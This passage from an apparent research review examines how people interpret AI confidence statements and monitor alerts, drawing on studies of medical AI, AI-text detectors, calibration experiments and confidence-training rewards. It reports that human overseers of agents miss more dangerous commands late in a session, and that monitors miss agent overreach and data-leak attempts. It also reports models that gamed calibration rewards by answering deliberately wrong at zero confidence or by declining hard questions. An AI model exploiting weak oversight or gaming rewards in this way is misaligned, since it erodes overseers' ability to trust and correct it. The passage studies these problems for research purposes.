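An overseer's hit rate can fall during a shift. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Like flags with a very low positive predictive value, permission prompts interrupt users often, and nearly always for harmless actions. Users approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the high approval rate. The testers were also working in a made-up environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so their overall hit rate of 13.6% may be too low an estimate for engineers guarding their own systems.

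In a Swedish trial, AI software and radiologists read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel of radiologists decided which of the flagged women to recall for more tests. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of women after a radiologist's flag and 4.6% after a flag from the AI, although the positive predictive value was 3.4% for the radiologists and 22% for the AI. Murphy describes the last two figures as shares of flagged exams, but they are almost certainly shares of the women recalled, because the panel recalled too few of the women the AI flagged to confirm cancer in 22% of them. On that reading, of every 1,000 women flagged by a radiologist, the panel recalled 142, and about 5 of those had cancer. Of every 1,000 flagged by the AI, it recalled 46, and about 10 of those had cancer.

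| | Radiologist's flag | AI's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recalled | 142 | 46 |
| Cancers found | about 5 | about 10 |

A flag from the AI thus led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as a flag from a radiologist, although the percentages suggest six times as often. The researchers took the low recall rate as a sign that radiologists trust AI less than they trust their colleagues. That may be right, but a panel that recalls only the clearest of the AI's cases will also find cancer in a larger share of those it recalls, and the figures don't show how many cancers the panel missed.

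Radiologists can also trust the AI too much, especially when it raises no alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly left a cancer unmarked. Eye tracking showed they spent less time looking at these images. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that four commercial chest X-ray systems made some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, but false positives rose and accuracy did not improve.

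Teachers often don't know what the number in an alarm refers to. As Schnell points out, "98% AI-generated" could be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. Turnitin, whose detector many schools buy, reports the share of the text, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A teacher who takes that number for the chance of cheating has misread the report, regardless of the base rate.

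The published error rates of these detectors show the effect of the base rate. *Reimagining pharmacology education* gives a hit rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 9% for a detector that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. If students used AI for 100 of 1,000 essays, it would flag 26 of those and 81 of the other 900. Turnitin claimed rates of 97% and 1% at launch, which would give 97 correct flags and 9 false ones. But if students used AI for only 10 of the 1,000 essays, about half of Turnitin's flags would be false. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* recounts that Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector after calculating that it would wrongly flag hundreds of papers in a year.

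### Disclosing how often the flags are wrong

An AI system can spare readers the calculation by stating what share of its flags, or of its clearances, are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the best test of this, a mock trial with 1,334 members of the public. Each person read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. In some versions, an AI system had also read the scan. Some people learned that 50% of the AI's flags were wrong, or that 1% of its clearances were. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

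| What people read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its clearances are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

In the brain case, one sentence about wrong flags cancelled the harm that the AI's flag had done to the radiologist's defence. The effects in the cancer case were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, with fewer than 140 people in each group. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to assume AI is perfect until someone tells them otherwise. However, the jurors were assigning blame and already knew that the patient had been ill, whereas an overseer has to decide whether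 a flag is correct.

In most studies of that second kind of decision, participants were told the AI's general accuracy, with mixed results. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians diagnosing prostate cancer from scans saw how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been on earlier cases. This did not significantly improve their results, and they still did worse than the AI alone. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who knew the AI's accuracy relied on it less when it was poor and so avoided the losses that others suffered. General accuracy is in any case a weak guide to whether a particular flag is correct. The monitor in the first example classifies 98% of all actions correctly, yet 96% of its flags are false alarms.

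No published study seems to have tested natural frequencies on people who oversee AI agents. Perhaps the closest is *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever from symptoms with an AI system's help. They were given the base rates in words, such as "very rare" for dengue. One version of the AI had seen far too many dengue cases in training and diagnosed it too often. Its advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, and as the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. So an alarm that goes off too often can change what people expect to find. But von Felten and colleagues did not compare words with counts, and the cases did not follow the stated base rates. In the version with unbiased AI, the three diseases were about equally common, so a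 participant who took "very rare" seriously would have misdiagnosed more cases.

### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection to using natural frequencies for AI agents is that nobody knows how many of their actions are harmful. Screening programmes have records of millions of women, but agents change with every new model and task. A precise figure such as "90 of 2,088" might therefore look like a recorded count when it is only a guess. Schulz and colleagues note that even doctors have to adjust the base rate to each patient, so no single set of counts is valid for everyone.

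Showing counts for several base rates is better than leaving the base rate out. Someone who reads only "hit rate 90%, false-alarm rate 2%" still has to decide how seriously to take a flag, and may take the 90% as the chance that the flag is correct. Mistaking the hit rate for that chance was the most common error with natural frequencies in Schulz and colleagues' single-test problem.

| Harmful actions in 100,000 | Real flags after the first check | Real flags after both checks |
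|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 2,009 (0.4%) | 7 of 107 (7%) |
| 100 | 90 of 2,088 (4.3%) | 72 of 172 (42%) |
| 1,000 | 900 of 2,880 (31%) | 720 of 819 (88%) |

The range is wide, but it may not affect the decision. If missing a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as the trouble of checking a flag, the overseer should check every flag, whichever of the three rows applies. If it is only 100 times as bad, checking the first monitor's flags is worthwhile in the lower two rows but not in the top one, so the company has a reason to find out which row applies. Some readers assume that one end of a range is the most likely value, so the alert should also show which row best fits the latest evidence.

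The table also assumes that the hit rate is known, which is optimistic. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. A full table would also have to vary the hit rate, which would soon make it too large to read during a shift.

Counting flags is a poor way to find the base rate. In theory, if f is the share of all actions that the monitor flags, h its hit rate and a its false-alarm rate, then

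base rate = (f − a) ÷ (h − a)

With 2,088 flags in 100,000 actions, this gives (0.02088 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 100 harmful actions in 100,000. But if the false-alarm rate is 1.9% rather than 2%, the answer is 213, and if it is 2.1%, the answer is below zero. When harm is rare, almost all flags are false, so a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate by more than 100%.

Checking a random sample of flags works better, because it measures the share of real flags directly and needs no base rate. If careful reviewers find that 21 of 500 flags are real, the true share is probably between 3% and 6%. The reviewers need to be much more attentive than Anthropic's testers, or they will count real flags as false. They also need to leave out staged attacks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor at OpenAI raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions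 of agent runs, and that the company's own tests set off many of those alerts. Counting the test alerts as real would overstate how often an ordinary alert is real.

A sample also goes out of date when the company changes its agents or gives them new work, so the alert should include when the sample was checked: "Of 500 flags like this one that staff checked in November, 21 were real. We have changed the agent since then."

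## Measuring whether readers understood

Researchers use "understood" for at least five different outcomes, so whether a reader understood an alert depends on which one is meant. For example, one overseer may remember that 21 of 500 flags were real and still treat the next flag as an emergency, while another may forget both numbers but correctly decide that the flag can wait.

### Five outcomes

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The dose is 250 mg. About 70% of my answers about drug doses are right." Each outcome needs its own test question.

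| Outcome | Test question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the number | "What share of its answers about doses did the chatbot say are right?" | 70% |
| Judging its size | "How likely do you think it is that 250 mg is right, from 0 to 100%?" | About 70%, for someone who knows nothing else |
| Inferring something new | "Of 200 answers like this one, about how many are wrong?" | 60 |
| Deciding well | "A wrong dose would cost you $100, and calling the pharmacist costs $20. Do you call?" | Yes, because 30% of $100 is $30 |
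| Feeling informed | "How well do you understand how reliable this answer is, from 1 to 7?" | None |

Readers can repeat the stated chance that a dose is right from memory, but they may still believe that the dose is almost certainly right. Asking them to infer something new from the number also tests their arithmetic, and asking them to make a decision also tests whether they can judge how bad each possible mistake would be. Asking readers for a probability, rather than whether a chance seems small or large, lets researchers compare their belief with the facts.

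Whether readers feel informed is the easiest outcome to measure and the least useful. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, warn that people's reports of satisfaction or confidence may have no clear relation, or even an inverse one, to how well they use information. Adding rating scales doesn't help much. Ventura and colleagues asked for separate ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between them. Ratings can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour, as happened when Nizri and colleagues altered the displayed probabilities.

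### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured what people believe about a model's answers when they see only its words. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini trivia questions.

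Participants never saw the model's confidence as a number. The researchers measured it as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The calibration gap is how much less closely readers' beliefs match the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The researchers measured it with expected calibration error. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured it with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

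| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

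For GPT-3.5, both gaps are 0.16. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap is a misleadingly small 0.02, because calibration error treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. The model was somewhat underconfident, while its readers were often overconfident. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers scored 0.084.

The choice of questions probably made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions from all levels of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 sampled trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected the usual 85% would have been 22 points too confident on average. The choice of questions affects the discrimination gap less, because raising a reader's confidence in every answer by the same amount doesn't change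 which answers they trust more.

In a second experiment, readers trusted answers more the longer the explanation was, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models began their answers with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about 9 words. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

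The last column of the table comes from a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently followed its confidence. The researchers kept only those judgments from the second experiment in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and they chose the boundaries between the three levels that worked best on the same data. That makes the results somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

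More accurate beliefs did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better option, such as a pharmacist to call.

### Later studies with newer models

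Two studies from 2026 examined similar questions with newer systems, though neither repeated the experiment exactly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The table's figures for the share of wrong answers accepted are calculated from other figures in the paper.

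| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

When half of the answers are wrong, the share of correct yes-or-no judgments equals the AUC. The range here, 0.54 to 0.60, is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with ordinary explanations.

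Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't fully support this, because the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion a little better. With about 25 people per row, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. People rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although those shown the full reasoning tied for the most correct judgments.

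Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system places it out of the person's sight. They showed 210 people recorded moves and asked how likely each was to be correct, how confident the AI seemed, and what they would do next. Separate questions are useful because people can notice that an AI system sounds sure and still not believe it.

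People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves, and their AUC was 0.50. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge wherever the move was wrong, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. But the researchers placed these hedges knowing which moves were wrong, and a working AI system doesn't have that information. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUC of only about 0.55, people's decisions did not improve. Hedges can help readers find errors only if the model tends to hedge more when it is wrong.

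### Separating the model's error from the reader's

Suppose a model says that each of a large set of answers has a 70% chance of being right, but only 60% are right, and readers believe on average that each has an 85% chance. The readers' belief is 25 points too high. Of these, 10 points are the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and 15 are the gap between the readers' belief and the stated confidence.

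belief − accuracy = (stated confidence − accuracy) + (belief − stated confidence)

85 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (85 − 70) = 10 + 15

The model's miscalibration accounts for 10 points and the readers' misreading for 15. A developer can remove the 10 points by making the model state 60%, but readers who still add 15 will believe 75%. "Misreading" is a loose term here, because some readers may understand the number but think it is too low. Asking them to repeat the number shows whether they misunderstood it or disagreed with it.

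Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. Li and Steyvers estimate in *Learning to Trust* (2026) that when an AI system reported 50% confidence, people new to it believed it was right about 65% of the time.

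If the model writes "likely" instead of 70%, researchers can still measure the total error of 25 points. To divide that error into parts, they must first assign a number to the word, and the size of each part depends on the number they choose.

| Number for "likely" | Where it comes from | Model's part | Readers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Bottom of the American intelligence range | −5 | +30 |
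| 70% | Median in a survey of people | +10 | +15 |
| 80% | GPT-4's usual interpretation | +20 | +5 |

Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing readers' beliefs with the model's internal confidence. But the gaps they measured this way combine the model's failure to put its confidence into words with readers' failure to interpret those words.

The two parts can also cancel out. If the model states 70% but is right 60% of the time, and readers believe 60%, the total error is zero because readers discount the claim by as much as the model exaggerates it. If the developer then corrects the model so that it states 60%, readers who keep discounting by the same amount will believe 50% and be worse informed than before, at least until they notice the change.

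Errors can also cancel out across readers. If half of them take a stated 70% to mean 100% and the other half take it to mean 40%, the average belief is 70%, though every reader is 30 points off. Researchers should therefore report the average size of individual errors as well as the average belief.

### The payoff from a statement

A mistaken belief does harm only if it changes a decision. If a reader believes a dose is 85% likely to be right when the true chance is 70%, and a wrong dose is five times as bad as the trouble of calling the pharmacist, the reader will skip a call they should have made. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad, the reader will call despite the mistake.

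Wu and colleagues propose comparing people's payoffs with those of an ideal user who sees the same information. They also calculate the payoff of an ideal user who knows only how common each outcome is. The difference between the two ideal users' payoffs is the most that the information could be worth.

For example, suppose a calibrated chatbot states 95% confidence in half of its dose answers and 70% in the other half. A wrong dose costs $100, and a call to the pharmacist costs $20 and always reveals the right dose. Without a call, a reader loses an average of $5 on each answer given at 95% and $30 on each given at 70%.

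| User | Calls at 95% | Calls at 70% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user who doesn't see the confidence | Never | Never | $17.50 |
| Ideal user who sees it | Never | Always | $12.50 |
| Actual readers | 10% of the time | 50% of the time | $15.75 |

The stated confidence could save $5 per answer, and the actual readers save $1.75, or 35% of that.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide such a loss into two parts. Their method is for cases where a person's own judgment differs from the AI's, but the same reasoning works here. The actual readers call about 30% of all answers, while the ideal user calls about 50%. Someone limited to calling about 30% would do best to make every call at the 70% level, at an average cost of $14.50. Calling too rarely therefore costs the readers $2.00, and calling about the wrong answers costs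 them $1.25. Advice on when to call might reduce the first loss. Reducing the second requires a display that makes 70% and 95% easier to tell apart.

This measure judges a decision by what the reader knew at the time. Someone who calls at 70% made a good choice even if the dose turns out to be right. But a yes-or-no decision shows little about what the reader believed, so Wu and colleagues suggest asking for that too. A reader who doesn't call and puts the probability at 70% has weighed the consequences badly, while one who puts it at 95% has probably misread the statement.

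### A fair comparison of formats

Many experiments on AI advice give people too little information to decide well. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 told participants enough, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. To do so, participants need to know their options, the payoff for each result, and either the chance of each result or enough information to calculate it.

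Existing experiments on format also varied other things, so a fair comparison would need a new experiment. The researchers would start with several hundred answers from one model, at confidence levels such as 55%, 70%, 85% and 95%. They would use separate questions to correct these levels, then draw answers at random within each level, so that about 70% of the answers shown at 70% were right. Every group of readers would see the same answers with the same reference class.

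| Format | One chance | Several figures to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Of my dose answers at this confidence, 70% are right." | "1% of actions are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones." |
| Simple frequency | "Of my dose answers at this confidence, 70 in 100 are right." | "10 in 1,000 actions are harmful. The monitor flags 90 in 100 harmful actions and 2 in 100 harmless ones." |
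| Natural frequency | Does not apply | "Of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900." |
| Word | "My dose answers at this confidence are likely to be right." | Does not apply |
| Result already calculated | Does not apply | "31% of flagged actions are harmful." |

A control group would learn only the model's overall accuracy or, for the monitor, the base rate. If frequencies help only by saving arithmetic, natural frequencies should beat percentages in the last column, and simple frequencies should have no advantage in either column. If people find counts easier to grasp than percentages, simple frequencies should help even when readers have only a single probability to interpret.

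The researchers would test participants' numeracy beforehand, recruit equal numbers of people with low and high scores, and assign formats at random within each group. If readers' average beliefs have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two formats takes about 400 people per format. Detecting whether the effect of format differs by 3 points between people with low and high numeracy takes about four times as many.

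Participants would state a belief and make a decision in every round. Questions that ask them to repeat the number, infer something new or rate how informed they feel should come at the end, because they draw attention to the statement. The researchers should also record whether people check an answer, since *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that a display can make people check less without changing how much they agree with the answer.

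Payment should reward honest beliefs and good decisions. The Brier score is suitable for beliefs, but the incentive is weak. If a perfect prediction earns $1, someone who states 85% when the chance is 70% loses only about 2 cents on average. Wu and colleagues use an imaginary experiment to show a similar problem. Participants read a weather forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. An ideal participant would earn 94 cents a round with the forecast and 92 cents without it, so participants have little reason to read it. Large bonuses with a small fixed payment would help. A bonus that goes only to the most accurate tenth of participants, like the one Ventura and colleagues offered on top of a fixed payment, may encourage bold guesses.

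The experiment should also last long enough for people to learn. Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result after each judgment.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
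| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI system that was consistently too sure or not sure enough. They found a reversed confidence scale much harder, and 44% of those who saw it never learned to use it well. The task was easier than real use, because the AI's confidence separated right and wrong answers so clearly that an ideal user could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, participants never found out the right answers, and their trust did not become better calibrated over 15 cases.

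A difference between formats in the first few rounds might therefore disappear with practice. To find out, the researchers would compare early and late rounds, with and without feedback. Participants would need many rounds to learn how often a realistic model is right at each confidence level. After 10 answers at 70%, the share that were right is typically off by 14.5 points, which is too much to distinguish 70% from 85%. After 40 answers it is off by about 7 points. Showing 40 answers at each of four confidence levels would take 160 rounds, probably spread over several days. The group with feedback would resemble overseers who learn how each flag they checked turned out, while the group without it would be closer to many chatbot users, who may never find out that an answer was wrong.

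## Training models to be understood

A developer who can measure what readers believe can also train a model to make those beliefs more accurate. Most researchers so far have pursued the simpler aim of training the model to state its confidence honestly as a number. A few have instead scored the reader's belief, which can be wrong even when the number is honest, because readers may misread or discount it.

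### A penalty that favours honest numbers

The Brier score, which researchers use to compare models, can also serve as a penalty during training. If a model states a confidence of q, and y is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the penalty is

(q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 0.7 pays 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. A model that states 0.9 pays 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p, the average penalty is

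p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Changing the stated number affects only the second part, which is zero when q equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the speaker gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more. Someone who gave the truth a 1% chance scores −4.6, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Training with either score requires only a record of which answers were right, so nobody needs to know the true chance for any single answer.

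Used alone, though, the Brier penalty teaches a model to give answers that are certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0, because that is the easiest way to avoid any penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the penalty with one point for a right answer. The model earns y − (q − y)², where q is its stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If q matches the answer's actual probability of being right, p, the reward averages p², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more on average.

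The balance between the two parts matters, as the average rewards show.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 70% chance | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus the penalty | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |
| The penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |

With a double penalty, a model scores better by failing any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that small models learn to do this. With the penalty alone, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got almost every question wrong. With the double penalty, its accuracy on the hardest questions in one set fell to 10%, compared with 21% when only correctness counted, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with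 a confidence of 0. It failed nearly every problem in one mathematics set, but its accuracy on another hardly changed, so the incentive does not always take effect. With the single penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

### Results of training for honest numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knows. Damani and colleagues compared this scoring method with their combined reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each training question required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level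 science.

| Training | Right, familiar questions | Calibration error | Right, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly removed the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis of its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But on unfamiliar questions, a typical gap of 21 percentage points remained, so an answer marked "90%" might have only a 70% chance of being right.

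Later researchers disagree about whether this training reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that Damani and colleagues' method noticeably reduced accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Their explanation is that in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence as well, so the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict during training. This is compatible with the calculation above, which describes the best possible result and not the steps towards it.

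Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning for correctness and, separately, the stated confidence for calibration. The target for confidence is based partly on how often the model answers a question correctly. If 5 of 8 attempts are right, it should be about 63% sure. On five sets of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched the accuracy of ordinary training and did 4.3% better than with the combined reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

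*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addressed the weakness on unfamiliar questions. Its model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The model loses points for being confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. If the answer is right, it loses points for any gap between the two numbers. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.48 for ordinary training.

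Part of that gain may come from a deliberate downward bias in the reward. Under the formula, the model's reward is highest when it states an answer confidence somewhat below the true chance of being correct, by an amount that depends on the weights of the extra penalties. The reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule. This bias helps a model that is overconfident on new subjects, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

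Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models state confidence within a narrow range. If a model hardly ever writes "40%", training has few chances to reinforce that answer, even when it would have scored better. The paper proposes training the model on written examples instead, teaching it to state low confidence for wrong answers without teaching it to imitate the reasoning behind those answers.

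A model can also use its confidence to decide whether to answer. In one scheme, the user sets a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right would lose 2 points on average and the model should decline. At 50%, the same answer would gain 0.4 points on average. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that wrong answers became rarer as the threshold rose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to follow a threshold written in the prompt. Setting a threshold is useful if the user knows the stakes in advance, though declining still withholds some right answers.

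The four teams whose rewards are compared above trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on questions with known answers. Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer to check against, and a model's calibration on those questions could be quite different.

### Scoring the reader's belief

To train for the reader's belief, a developer replaces the stated confidence q with b, the probability a reader gives after reading the message. The penalty becomes (b − y)², which is smallest on average when the reader's probability matches the true chance. The message no longer has to contain a number, because a hedge, a detail or a confident tone also affects what readers believe.

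In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B in this way to write whole paragraphs. They used the logarithmic score instead of the Brier penalty.

1. Llama writes eight draft paragraphs on the subject of a trivia question.
2. Anthropic's Claude 2 merges the drafts into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence that reflects how many drafts contain it. Llama learns to imitate these merged paragraphs.
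3. Llama writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader receives it with the trivia question and divides its belief among the possible answers.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The simulated reader consisted of two language models trained on Claude 2's forecasts. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability. Deliberately offering only a wrong answer earned no reward, because the reader then gave the right answer no probability. But the probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so a paragraph could in principle have earned a high reward by leading the reader to give several answers a probability of 90% each. The researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

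They then tested the paragraphs on people, using 1,008 trivia questions.

| Model | Readers' top answers right | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After all four steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first model stated no confidence and readers treated its answers as certain, so its error of 0.404 is the share of answers that were wrong. Most of the improvement came from learning to state any confidence, and the reader's reward accounts for the smaller drop from 0.163 to 0.116.

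The people in this test were also unusually careful readers. Of 117 applicants, 32 passed a first test, and the researchers kept the 15 who did best on a longer second test. They told these readers to take the text literally, and later removed five whose judgments had drifted away from Claude's. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages. The experiment shows that attentive people can use such paragraphs well, but it excluded many of the misreadings that make the choice of format matter.

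Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, asked a simpler question of the reader, namely whether to accept an answer.

1. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times and expresses its confidence in words.
2. A second copy of Mistral-7B plays the listener. It sees each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it has to judge by how sure the text sounds.
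3. The researchers rank the responses. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects are equally good. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong one that it accepts is worst.
4. Training makes the better response in each pair more likely.

Five people then judged answers to 100 questions, leaving out those they already knew.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
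|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 41 of 79 |
| After training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 54 of 78 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Learning which answers were right explains only part of the gain. In tests with the simulated listener, training on correctness alone raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.58, while training with the listener raised it to 0.74.

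Some of the improvement may reflect refusals. The trained model declined 25% of the test questions, compared with under 1% before training, and these were mostly questions the original model tended to get wrong. The ranking in step 3 may have encouraged this, because it places a rejected wrong answer level with an accepted right one, so a model gains little by trying a hard question. The trained model also learned to sound authoritative when it was right. For example, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason when asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

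Since then, most researchers have gone back to scoring the number a model outputs. Two later projects include components that reader-based training could use. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a confidence score. Its developers checked the scores against people's ratings, and it needs little enough computing power to run during training. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent a phrase by the distribution of probabilities readers might take from it, rather than by a single average.

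### Letting the model choose the format

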